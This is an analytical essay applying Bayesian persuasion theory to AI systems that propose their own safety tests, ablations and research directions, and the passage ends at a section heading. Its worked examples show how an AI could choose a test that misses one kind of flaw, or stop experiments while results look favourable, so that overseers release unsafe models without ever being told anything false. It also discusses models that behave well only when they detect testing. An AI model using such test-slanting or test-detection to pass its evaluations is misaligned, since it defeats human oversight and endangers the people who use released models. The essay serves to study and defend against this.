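# Bayesian persuasion when an AI chooses which safety experiments to run

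## How choosing an experiment can shift beliefs without a lie

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how one party can influence another by choosing what to investigate. The first party picks an investigation, the second sees the outcome and acts on it, and the two may want different things. The second party is rational and knows both how the investigation works and what the first party wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the first party can often still gain on average without reporting anything false.

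The theory matters for AI safety because AI systems have begun to propose tests and studies that people use to judge AI systems. A company's staff may run such a test faithfully, interpret the results correctly, and still release more unsafe models than they would have with a different test.

### Reading one test

The *state* is the unknown fact on which a decision depends, which here is whether a new model is safe. An *experiment* is any procedure whose chance of each result depends on the state, such as a safety evaluation or a drug trial. The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a state before seeing the result, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *sender* chooses the experiment, and the *receiver* sees the result and decides. Below, the sender is usually an AI system, and the receiver is a person or an institution.

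Suppose the receiver's prior is 60% that the model is safe, and the AI proposes a test, test A, which a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe model 30% of the time. The 30% is the *false-pass rate*. Out of 100 such models 60 are safe, and on average 54 of those pass. So do 12 of the 40 unsafe ones. A pass therefore puts the model in a group of 66, of which 54 are safe, and the posterior is 54/66, or about 82%. Bayes' rule is the same arithmetic as a formula:

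P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) / P(pass) = 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

Of the 34 models that fail, 6 are safe, so a fail takes the posterior down to about 18%.

Safe models always pass test B, but so do half of the unsafe ones. The AI could instead have proposed a *fully revealing experiment*, one whose result shows with certainty whether a model is safe. All the safe models would pass it, and none of the unsafe ones.

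| Experiment | Chance of a pass | Posterior after a pass | Posterior after a fail | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 66% | 82% | 18% | 60% |
| Test B | 80% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Fully revealing | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |

### Why the average cannot move

The last column of the table never changes. This illustrates *Bayes plausibility*, the requirement that the posteriors, each weighted by the probability of its result, average to the prior. The requirement holds because every safe model either passes or fails, so the two groups together contain 60 safe models whatever the test.

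If a pass raises the receiver's confidence, a fail must therefore lower it, and the two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. Test A raises the posterior by 22 points in 66% of cases and lowers it by 42 points in 34%, so the weighted rise and fall are each about 14 points.

So the sender cannot raise the receiver's average belief, only choose how it spreads. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only limit rationality imposes, since some experiment can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior. In that experiment, the probability of a result in a given state is the desired posterior for that state, times the overall probability of the result, divided by the state's prior. Suppose the prior that a model is safe is 60%, and the sender wants a pass to raise it to 80% two times in three and a fail to lower it to 20% the rest of the time. Safe models must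 then pass with probability 0.8 × (2/3) / 0.6, about 89%, and unsafe ones with probability 0.2 × (2/3) / 0.4, about 33%.

The spread of beliefs matters because the receiver's decision changes abruptly at a threshold. Suppose she releases a model only if she thinks it at least 70% likely to be safe; this is her *release threshold*. With no test, her belief stays at 60% and she releases nothing. With the fully revealing experiment, she releases 60 models in 100, all safe. With test B, she releases 80, of which 20 are unsafe. She reads the result correctly, since three in four of the passing models are safe, but a sender who gains from every release does better with test B. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general condition for such a gain: the receiver would not take the sender's preferred action by default, and small shifts of belief around the prior would not change what she does. Bad news then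 does not hurt the sender, because the receiver was going to refuse anyway. Their opening example, in which a prosecutor chooses what to investigate to persuade a judge, has the same structure.

All of this protects the receiver only to the extent that her prior is accurate. Suppose she believes 60 of the 100 models are safe, but only 30 are. Under test B, the 30 safe models pass along with 35 unsafe ones. She releases all 65, believing that 75% of them are safe, when the true share is 46%. The standard model excludes this problem by assuming that the sender and receiver have the same prior.

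### Talk, silence and commitment

An AI could also skip the experiment and write that the model is safe. If it would write this whether or not the model is safe, the statement is not evidence either way, and by Bayes' rule the receiver's belief stays at 60%. Economists call such unverifiable messages cheap talk, and they are informative only to the extent that the two parties' interests overlap.

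Hiding results is a different case, in which the sender can withhold a genuine finding but cannot forge one. If the receiver knows that test A took place and that the sender reports only passes, she can infer a fail from silence, and her belief moves to 18%. Hiding a fail can seriously mislead her only if she does not know that anyone ran the test.

In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, a review of the field, Kamenica (2019) compares persuasion with these older models and says the difference is the sender's greater power of *commitment*. Commitment means that the sender fixes the design before anyone knows the result, and that the receiver gets the result as it came out. In the original paper's words, the sender "cannot distort or conceal information" afterwards. The sender first picks the experiment, and the receiver sees which one it is. Chance then determines the state and the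 result, and the receiver sees the result before she acts. Kamenica also reports that a sender who may withhold findings reaches the same outcomes as one with full commitment, provided he must choose in public how much to look at and cannot forge what he shows. Much of the sender's influence therefore comes from the public choice of what to look at.

Commitment is believable for different reasons in different cases. A prosecutor in the United States has a legal duty to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A school publishes its grading policy and applies it to a whole cohort. A sender who meets one receiver after another may have a reputation to keep.

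In the realistic version for an AI system, the AI writes a protocol that specifies which prompts to use, how many runs to do, what counts as a failure, and what score is a pass. People then run it on machines the AI does not control and read the complete output. The design is public, anyone can check the outcome, and the AI has no influence after it writes the design. This setup can include follow-up tests. Kamenica points out that a plan such as "if the model fails, run another test" is just a larger experiment, provided the receiver sees all of it. The setup also works when no available test could settle whether a model is safe, because one can redefine the state as the result of the best test the sender could run.

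The receiver must also understand the design, which is a harder condition to meet than seeing it. She needs to know the false-pass rate, which is how often an unsafe model would pass, and she may not be able to work it out even when the protocol and all its code are public. A school's grading policy is simple enough for employers to learn what a grade is worth, but a new evaluation may not be, when the system proposing it knows more about models than the receiver does. The AI's commitment to the design is also weaker if it writes the software that runs and scores the test.

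### What an AI may choose, and how much of this work it does now

A laboratory can let an AI choose experiments at several levels. The AI could pick the *evaluation*, the test of behaviour that a model must pass, and with it the false-pass rate. It could pick the *ablation*, an experiment that removes or disables one part of a system to see what that part does. Someone who wants a safety filter to look unimportant has reason to disable it where little depended on it. Or the AI could pick the *research direction*, which gives it the widest power of the three because the receiver's beliefs about a question that nobody studies stay at the prior.

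Evidence of AI progress in such work comes mainly from the companies that build the systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives self-reported estimates for coding agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer. Between March and October 2026, their rate of success without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks mostly involve execution, and OpenAI describes humans as still central.

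Anthropic's self-reported index is more relevant to who chooses the experiment. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covered the index's publication in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the share of work Claude leads was under 1% in February, and that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the highest level, the AI would identify the problem itself and decide what work it needs, but Anthropic found none of its measured work there. A high-level prompt leaves many details open, and if the task is a safety test, the false-pass rate may well depend on them.

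There is also some evidence on judgement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark for that skill fifteen months later. According to a summary of the report by gentic.news, the best model picked a better next step than the human had in the middle of research sessions in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Choosing which problems matter remained a human strength.

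Outside checks are few. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* sets out its main figures. METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). AI accounted for most of the acceleration, largely as a research assistant, with human researchers in control. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, bases that determination on expected future models rather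 than current ones.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that evidence of this sort depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A reader of the figures is in the receiver's position, and the companies chose what to measure. The figures also measure only how much work AI systems do, not whether a system favours one result over another.

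### From Blackwell to AI testing

The mathematics predates the term "Bayesian persuasion". In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one experiment is better than another for every possible decision-maker exactly when adding noise to its results can reproduce the other's results. By that standard the fully revealing experiment beats both tests above, but neither A nor B beats the other, because a receiver with a release threshold of 80% can use only A and one with a threshold of 10% can use only B. Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo (2007) studied what a sender gains by controlling a flow of public information, in a model with two states and a sequence of two-valued signals. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal (2010) worked out the best disclosure policy under particular assumptions about preferences and the receiver's alternatives. Kamenica and Gentzkow then dropped most of the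 special assumptions, allowing any prior and any preferences, and noted that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used very similar methods for repeated games.

The recent paper *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying this theory to AI evaluation. It argues that tests will stop being informative unless their designers allow for models that reason about the test. In its example, a company tests a coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and releases it for use on 10,000 only if no test turns up deliberately insecure code. The prior probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to write insecure code once in use, is 50%. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on a fixed 1% of tasks, in tests and in real use, a clean test record would lower that probability to less than 1 in 20,000. If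 it can tell tests from real use, it behaves well in every test, and a clean record leaves the probability at 50%.

In an intermediate case, the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, gains nothing from secure code, and chooses the sabotage rate that benefits it most, which is about one task in a thousand. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, after which it plants about ten vulnerabilities. With 37% as the false-pass rate, Bayes' rule still gives a 27% chance of misalignment after a clean record. More tests do not always help. If real tasks often carry an unmistakable sign that they are real, an assistant that sees no such sign can infer that it is probably being tested and comply, so even ten times as many tests would catch nothing.

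Kovařík and colleagues assume only that the AI behaves as if it reasoned strategically, not that it has desires or understanding. Training on a score might produce such behavior without any intent to persuade. They briefly suggest using information design, together with mechanism design (the theory of setting the rules of a game), to find general results about which testing procedures can work. One obstacle they name is that existing frameworks assume players remember their earlier moves, whereas a deployed copy of a model may have no memory of its tests. In their models people choose the tests and the AI takes them, but an AI that proposes the tests has the designer's role.

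## An AI designs the test that decides a release

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce their theory with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor values a conviction at 1 and an acquittal at 0, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

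Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is therefore exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts all 60, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

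When this judge acquits, she is certain the defendant is innocent, because an investigation that cleared some guilty defendants would lose the prosecutor convictions and gain him nothing. When she convicts, the evidence is only just strong enough to persuade her. If it were stronger, the prosecutor could have incriminated a few more innocent people and still won. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both properties for a much wider class of problems. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone without it, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, also 70 in total.

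### The same problem with a model release

Suppose an AI proposes a safety test and a human decides whether to release the model. Both believe the model has a 60% chance of being safe. The human gains 1 if she releases a safe model, loses 9 if she releases an unsafe one, and gets 0 if she holds the model back. If she believes the model is safe with probability p, her expected gain from releasing it is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9. This is zero at p = 0.9, so 0.9 is her release threshold. The AI gains 1 from any release and 0 otherwise, though this payoff need not mean that it wants releases.

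Suppose a safe model passes the test with probability s and an unsafe one with probability u. The human releases after a pass only if the pass takes her to 90%:

0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4u) ≥ 0.9, which simplifies to u ≤ s/6

The AI wants as many passes as possible, so it maximises 0.6s + 0.4u within that limit. Raising s adds passes and also loosens the limit on u, so the AI sets s to 1 and then u to 1/6. Safe models always pass, unsafe ones pass one time in six, and the human releases with probability 0.6 + 0.4/6, or 2/3.

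Out of 300 models, 180 are safe and 120 are unsafe. All the safe models pass the test, and so do 20 of the unsafe ones. The human releases the 200 models that pass, exactly 90% of which are safe. She gains 1 for each safe model she releases and loses 9 for each unsafe one, so her gains and losses are both 180.

| Test | Chance of release | Unsafe share of released models | Human's expected payoff |
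|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0 |
| The AI's best test | 67% | 10% | 0 |
| Fully revealing | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |

The AI's test leaves her no worse off on average than having no test, since she could always have ignored it. But it uses up the whole benefit that testing could have brought her. Greater caution does not get that benefit back. If an unsafe release cost her 99, her threshold would be 0.99 and the AI would cut the false-pass rate to about 1.5%. She would then release about 61% of models, and her expected payoff would still be 0. (She could do better by committing in advance to a stricter threshold than her payoffs justify, which the case of drug approval takes up.)

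An ordinary-looking protocol can produce a false-pass rate of one in six. Suppose unsafe models come in six equally common kinds, each with its own flaw, and the AI writes a test that reliably finds five of the flaws and does not look for the sixth. Nothing in the test report is false. A human who knew about all six kinds and read the protocol would calculate the false-pass rate correctly, and she would still release the model after a pass.

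The result depends on the AI being free to choose any test. In the 2009 version of their paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly say that the prosecutor can choose any investigation. When only a few tests are available, the outcome can be much better for the receiver. If the AI could propose only the three tests from the previous section, a pass on test A would raise this human's confidence to 82% and a pass on test B would raise it to 75%, both short of the 90% she needs. An AI that wanted releases would have to propose the fully revealing test, and she would get her 0.6.

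The human's exact indifference after a pass also matters little. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. If the human refused to release instead, the AI could lower the false-pass rate from 16.7% to 16%. A pass would then raise her confidence in safety to 90.4%, and she would strictly prefer to release. The chance of release would fall from 66.7% to 66.4%, and her payoff would rise to 0.024. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) identifies conditions under which Kamenica and Gentzkow's results hold however the receiver breaks ties.

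### Solving the problem with a graph

The algebra above works for one test with two results. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a graph. The horizontal axis shows the human's probability that the model is safe, from 0 to 1, and the curve shows the AI's expected payoff when she holds that belief. In the running example, the curve is at 0 until the probability reaches 0.9, and at 1 from there on.

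A test with two results gives two points on this curve, one for each posterior. The AI's expected payoff from the test is the height, at the prior of 0.6, of the straight line between those points, because the weights that average the posteriors to 0.6 also average the payoffs. For the fully revealing test, the line runs from the bottom left corner to the top right, and its height at the prior is 0.6. Test A has posteriors of 0.18 and 0.82, where the curve is at 0, so the AI's expected payoff is 0. The highest line available at the prior runs from the bottom left corner to the point where the curve jumps, at a posterior of 0.9, and its height there is 0.6/0.9, or 2/3.

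Doing this for every possible prior produces a second curve, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call the *concave closure*. It is the lowest curve that never runs below the original and never dips below a straight line between two of its own points. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.9, and is level from there on. Constructing it is called *concavification*, a term that goes back to Aumann and Maschler. The height of the concave closure at the prior is the most the sender can get from any experiment, and the gap between the two curves at that point is what persuasion adds. In the courtroom example, the concave closure rises twice as fast as the belief until 0.5, so at a prior of 0.3 its height is 0.6, the conviction rate found above.

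The graph also shows that the AI gains nothing from a test when the human's prior is 90% or more, where the lid and the curve coincide. She would release the model untested, and an informative test could only put that release at risk. At a prior of 95%, an untested release is worth 0.5 to her and a fully revealing test is worth 0.95, but the AI has no reason to propose that test. The gap between the lid and the curve is widest just below the 90% threshold. At a prior of 89%, she releases nothing without a test, but the AI's best test gets her to release 99% of the time.

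The shape of the curve depends on the decision. Suppose the human chooses what share of users will get the model, and the AI wants that share to be large. If the share rises slowly at low confidence and quickly at high confidence, for example as the square of her belief, the curve bends upwards (it is convex). Without a test, the model would go to 36% of users. A fully revealing test raises the average to 60%, and no other test does as well, so the AI prefers full disclosure. If the share is the square root of her belief, the curve bends downwards. The model would then go to 77% of users without a test and an average of 60% with full disclosure, so the AI prefers no test. If the share equals her belief, the average is 60% under every test, and the AI has no reason to prefer any of them.

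Making a decision more gradual can therefore weaken the incentive to slant a test. Suppose the human rounds that last share to the nearest tenth, rounding up at the midpoint. The AI can raise the average share by five percentage points with a test that moves her belief to 55% or 65% with equal probability, since she then releases to 60% or 70% of users. With finer steps it would gain less. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the gain from persuasion may become arbitrarily small as the number of options grows. But gradual release suits only some risks. With the payoffs of the running example, the human would lose 1.8 on average by giving an untested model to 60% of users, and she would do better to hold it back.

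### An AI that already knows whether it is safe

So far we have assumed that the AI knows no more than the human when it proposes the test. That may be wrong if the model under test is the AI itself, or a close copy. In that case, the AI learns whether it is safe before it proposes a test. The human sees the proposal before the result, so she may be able to learn something from the proposal alone.

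Perez-Richet (2014), in *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, solves almost exactly this problem. The sender knows whether its type is high or low and wants approval from a receiver who wants to approve only high types. Here the sender is the AI, and the high type is a safe one. If a fully revealing test is available, a safe AI can guarantee its release by proposing that test, so it will not propose one it might fail. An unsafe AI would reveal that it is unsafe by proposing a different test, so both types propose the same one, and safe AIs always pass it.

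A safe AI has no stake in how often unsafe ones pass, so in the running example any false-pass rate from 0 to 1/6 is consistent with equilibrium, and the human's payoff can be anywhere between 0.6 and 0. Perez-Richet shows that modest further assumptions can select either end of this range. If the outcome must be one that neither type could improve on without hurting the other, unsafe AIs pass one time in six, the same rate as when the AI had no private information. If the AI cares first about release and then, as a tie-breaker, about how confident the human is in its safety, the only remaining equilibrium is full revelation, in which unsafe AIs never pass.

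The human also cannot treat a weak proposal as evidence that the system is unsafe. In the equilibrium where the test has a false-pass rate of one in six, safe and unsafe systems both propose that test, so she learns nothing from the choice of test.

A safe AI's self-interest rules out tests that sometimes fail safe models. Perez-Richet considers tests whose scores follow a bell curve, centred higher for high types (here, safe AIs) than for low types. Every imprecise test of this kind sometimes fails high types and sometimes passes low ones. If the receiver would otherwise refuse, the high type insists on the most precise test and the low type has to choose it too. Full revelation is then the only outcome that survives Perez-Richet's selection rules. If the receiver would otherwise approve, the high type may prefer either the most precise test or the least precise one, depending on which tests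 are available. The outcome can then switch from the least informative test to the most informative if the tests improve slightly or a regulator slightly raises the minimum standard.

In *Informed Information Design*, Skreta and Koessler (2022) ask more generally which experiments an informed sender could not credibly replace with one it prefers. When one receiver makes a yes-or-no decision and the sender wants "yes" in every state, they show that the sender's best experiment under ordinary commitment meets this requirement and is an equilibrium. The AI's private knowledge therefore need not help the human. Adding a third decision that the sender likes more than "yes" changes this result. In their example, a bad type gets through the original test 40% of the time. If the receiver can also give a better reward when she is more than two-thirds sure that the type is good, a good type will insist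 on getting that reward, and a bad type can then get through at most 10% of the time.

In a release, the third decision might be to let the model run without restrictions once the human is 98% sure it is safe. Suppose this is worth 1.05 to the AI, and a restricted release is worth 1. An AI that knew nothing about its own safety would still aim for 90%, because with a 98% target it would lose more by passing less often than it would gain from the extra 0.05. An AI that knew it was safe would get 1 from the 90% test and 1.05 from a fully revealing one, so it would reject the 90% test. Any test that always gave a safe model the full reward could pass unsafe models at most about 3% of the time, so the small extra reward for stronger evidence would cut the false-pass rate by four-fifths.

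An AI may also have only partial knowledge of its safety. Hedlund (2017) studies this case in *Bayesian persuasion by a privately informed sender*. The sender prefers the receiver to be more optimistic, and Hedlund uses a standard rule to discard equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs about unexpected choices. In every remaining equilibrium, either the test reveals the state or the choice of test reveals what the sender knew. A demanding test is a worse gamble for a sender with doubts, so a confident sender can set itself apart by accepting one. To do so, it has to choose a more informative test than it would have needed if nobody had private knowledge. This hurts the sender and benefits the receiver. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) also finds a unique equilibrium in which the choice of experiment reveals what the sender knew, in a model where the state has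 two values and experiments cost money to run.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a single release decision. *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion* (Hedlund, 2024) assumes that the sender's payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief. This fits a gradual rollout, but in the running example the payoff jumps at a belief of 90%. The results also require that the AI's proposals depend on whether it is safe, and that the human knows how they depend on it. If safe and unsafe systems propose the same evaluations because they learned to write them from the same data, the proposal carries no information about whether the AI is safe.

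### When the AI and the human start from different beliefs

*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops the assumption of a shared prior. Each side knows the other's prior but keeps its own. Neither rules out a state that the other thinks possible. They also agree on how likely each result of the experiment is in each state.

Under these conditions each side's posterior fixes the other's, whatever the experiment. With two states the rule is simplest in odds, the probability of safety divided by the probability of danger:

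human's posterior odds = AI's posterior odds × (human's prior odds / AI's prior odds)

Suppose the human still starts at 60%, or odds of 1.5, and the AI at 90%, or odds of 9. The human's odds are then always one-sixth of the AI's, so a pass that takes her to 90% takes the AI to about 98%. Disagreement therefore gives the AI no new ways to move the human's beliefs, and changes only how likely the AI thinks each result is.

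In the running example, the AI's best test stays the same. The human's prior and threshold limit the false-pass rate to 1/6, and the AI wants as many passes as that limit allows, whatever it believes itself. But the human now expects a pass 67% of the time, while the AI expects one 92% of the time. The AI therefore expects the human's posterior to average 82.5%, well above her prior of 60%. Bayes plausibility still holds when each side forecasts its own beliefs, but no longer when it forecasts the other side's.

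The human's actual outcome depends on who is right about how many such models are safe. If 90% are, she gains 0.75 on average from the AI's test, compared with 0.9 from a fully revealing one. If only 30% are, as in the previous section's case of a mistaken prior, she loses 0.75 on average and would have done better with no test.

Alonso and Câmara point out that open disagreement can also describe a receiver who overlooks the sender's private information. If the human fails to realise that the AI had private information when it chose the test, and the AI takes this into account, the AI will choose as if the two simply had different priors. She then lacks the protection that the rational human in the last subsection gets by drawing conclusions from the AI's proposal.

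Disagreement has a larger effect on gradual decisions. When the human releases to a share of users equal to her belief that the system is safe, an AI with the same prior has no reason to prefer one test to another. If she starts at 60% and the AI starts at 90%, the AI expects a fully revealing test to raise the share to 90% on average, and prefers that test to any other. An AI that starts at 30% expects the same test to cut the share to 30% on average, and prefers no test.

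With three or more states, a sender can usually find something to test even when the receiver is over-optimistic. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy. The policy's value to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the value he expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, so she expects a value of 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%, so he expects 1.7. The politician therefore expects that revealing the truth would reduce his effort from 1.7 to 1.1 on average.

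Her best experiment reveals only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it is not, only the two extreme values remain, and he thinks the higher is five times as likely as the lower, so his effort rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the value is not 1.5, while he thinks the chance is 60%. She therefore expects his effort to average 1.8, which is more than if she had tested nothing. Alonso and Câmara prove that when the receiver's action equals the value he expects and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action, some experiment benefits the sender for almost every pair of priors. When the sender always wants a higher action, and experiments would be worthless to her under a shared prior, the better a result of her best experiment is for her, the more likely she thinks it is relative to what the receiver thinks. An AI that proposes research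 questions has much the same freedom, since it can look for questions whose answers it expects and the human does not.

Alonso and Câmara also describe a real trial of body-worn cameras in some American police departments. Every officer in the trial could watch the recording before writing a report, which critics argued would influence the reports. The designers could have told some officers to write first, at no extra monetary cost, but Alonso and Câmara say they chose not to for strategic reasons. The trial therefore didn't change people's beliefs about how large that influence was.

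### Two objections from LessWrong

On LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, an economist new to the field asked whether Bayesian persuasion could help with learning from AI systems that might be persuasive. The replies were doubtful. One commenter objected that the framework requires a list of all possible states of the world in advance. The commenter conceded that the list need not describe the world atom by atom, and that for a narrow question it could cover only the relevant considerations, but still expected it to be practically impossible to draw up in most cases.

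A release decision avoids part of this difficulty because the human's payoff depends only on whether the model is safe or unsafe. She can set a threshold without listing everything a model might do. But she needs a nearly complete list to calculate the false-pass rate, which is an average over all the ways a model can be unsafe. Suppose that, in the example where the test looks for five flaws out of six, there is a seventh kind of unsafe model, as common as each of the others, that the human has never thought of and the test does not detect. If the overall share of unsafe models is still 40%, the false-pass rate is 2/7, but she believes it is 1/6. Only 84% of the models she releases are safe, and she loses about 0.43 on average when she expected to break even.

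The objection is therefore right that the standard model leaves something out, but that missing piece makes the human's position worse. An AI that knew of the seventh flaw could exploit her ignorance of it, and one that didn't could cause the same loss by accident.

The other objection was that people choose the AI's reward. A prosecutor's preferences are given, but a developer could penalise an AI very heavily for refusing to say which state holds. The objector thought the much bigger challenge was getting the AI to answer truthfully, a problem that Bayesian persuasion assumes is already solved. This is fair for reports the AI writes. When people run the test themselves, the result can be accurate even if the AI is dishonest, but the problem of who chose the test remains. A penalty for refusal doesn't solve that problem, because the AI that proposes the five-flaw test has refused nothing,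 and people would have to know that a better test existed to penalise the proposal.

A more promising reward uses the curvature result, also mentioned in the economist's question, that a sender whose payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs discloses everything. A developer might reward the AI according to how far its test moves the human from uncertainty, for instance by the square of the distance between her posterior and 50%. In the running example, the fully revealing test would then earn 0.25 and the test with the one-in-six false-pass rate would earn 0.19. One respondent doubted that this would work outside the model, because an AI's moves might cause a real judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. The worry applies here because the AI would be rewarded as much for making people wrongly certain as for making them rightly certain.

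Developers could instead penalize the AI for unsafe releases. Suppose it gets a payoff of 1 for each release but loses D if the model is unsafe and someone finds out. If unsafe models are found out with probability q, an unsafe release is worth 1 − qD to the AI. As long as this value is positive, the AI's best test is still the one derived at the start, with a false-pass rate of 1/6, even if the AI values an unsafe release only a hundredth as much as a safe one. If the value is negative, the AI prefers the fully revealing test. Partial alignment therefore doesn't help the human in this example, and Kamenica and Gentzkow find that in other problems, bringing the two sides' preferences closer can even reduce how much the sender communicates.

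The reward can therefore solve the problem if the penalty, D, is large enough relative to the chance of discovery. If people eventually identify one unsafe release in ten, D must be more than ten times the reward for a release. If they identify only one in a hundred, it must be more than a hundred times that reward. The AI's choices must also follow the reward the developer wrote down, which training does not guarantee.

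## A series of ablations and the choice of what to study next

In the running example so far, the AI could write a test with any false-pass rate it chose. An AI research assistant may have much less freedom. Suppose it can run only standard ablations whose accuracy it cannot adjust, and everyone can see every result in a shared log. The AI decides only whether to run another ablation. *Influence through ignorance* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2007) showed that this control is enough to persuade.

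Their working-paper version, *A Theory of Influence* (2005), sets out the model in full. A leader and a decision-maker share a prior over two states. At each step, the leader chooses whether to produce another signal. Each signal costs nothing and points to the true state with a fixed probability above one half. Both see it at the same time, and the decision-maker acts once the leader stops. The leader has no private information and cannot hide a signal, alter it or change its accuracy.

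### Stopping while ahead

This example uses the same release decision and payoffs, with a prior of 60% and a threshold of 90%. Each ablation gives a favourable result for 75% of safe models and 25% of unsafe ones. Given whether the model is safe, the results are independent. A favourable result triples the odds that the model is safe, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. Because opposite results cancel, the final odds depend only on the prior and the lead, which is the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones.

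| Lead | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is safe | 14% | 33% | 60% | 82% | 93% |

The human releases the model only if favourable results lead unfavourable ones by two or more. If the laboratory fixes the plan at two ablations, both must be favourable. That happens for 56% of safe models and 6% of unsafe ones, so she releases the model 36% of the time.

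Now suppose the AI continues until the lead reaches two in either direction. Its chance of getting a release follows from Bayes plausibility, applied one step at a time. At 60%, the next ablation takes the human to 82% with probability 0.55 and to 33% with probability 0.45, which averages to 60%. The same is true at every later belief. If no single step moves the average, no rule for stopping that looks only at past results can move it either. (Deciding from the results so far whether to collect more is called *optional stopping*.) The series ends at 93.1% with some probability q and at 14.3% otherwise, so:

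0.931q + 0.143(1 − q) = 0.6, which gives q = (0.6 − 0.143) / (0.931 − 0.143) = 0.58

Brocas and Carrillo prove the general version. From a prior p, the belief reaches an upper level H before a lower level L with probability (p − L) / (H − L). Of every 100 models, 58 are released, of which 54 (93.1%) are safe and four are unsafe. So 90% of the safe models and 10% of the unsafe ones are released.

The AI can do better by continuing until the lead is favourable, however bad the results have been. L then falls towards 0 and the chance of release rises towards 0.6/0.931, or 64%. Every safe model eventually reaches a favourable lead, after four ablations on average, and so does one unsafe model in nine. Even if the AI gives up at a lead of minus four, the chance of release is already 63.7%.

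| Plan | Chance of release | Unsafe models released | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ablations | 36% | 6% | 0.11 |
| Four ablations | 46% | 5% | 0.26 |
| Until a lead of two either way | 58% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Until a favourable lead of two | 64% | 11% | 0.20 |
| As many as the human wants | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |

The human does better with the AI's open-ended series than with a fixed plan of two ablations, because the fixed plan holds back 44% of safe models, while the series eventually clears them all. She does better still with a fixed plan of four. By deciding when to stop, the AI keeps her at 0.20, when she could approach 0.60 if she made that decision and ablations were free.

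Her payoff is as high as 0.20 only because the ablations are coarse. Her belief jumps from 82% to 93%, past the point where the AI would like to stop. With ablations that point the right way 55% of the time, the AI needs a lead of nine, which raises her belief to 90.1%. The AI then gets a release 66.6% of the time, and her payoff falls to about 0.01. Brocas and Carrillo ignore this overshoot and find that signal accuracy affects only how long the series takes. In their formula, the share of bad cases that end in the leader's preferred action is the prior odds times (1 − threshold) / threshold. Here that is 1.5 × 1/9, or one in six, the same false-pass rate as in the best test the AI could have designed from scratch. With an even prior and a threshold of two-thirds, the share is one in two.

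A short menu of tests therefore protects the human less when the AI can run tests repeatedly than when it can run only one. One pass on test B, which all safe models and half of unsafe ones pass, left her short of the threshold, so the AI had to offer the fully revealing test. But if an unsafe model's results are independent across runs, it has only a one-in-eight chance of passing three times, so three passes raise her belief that the model is safe to 92%, above the threshold. The AI then gets a release 65% of the time, more than the 60% from full revelation, and her payoff drops from 0.60 to 0.15. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023) show more generally, in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, that a sender with a restricted set of experiments can sometimes match the unrestricted optimum by running them in sequence. When a best plan exists, there is one in which the next experiment depends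 only on the receiver's current belief.

### Why a reader who sees everything still loses

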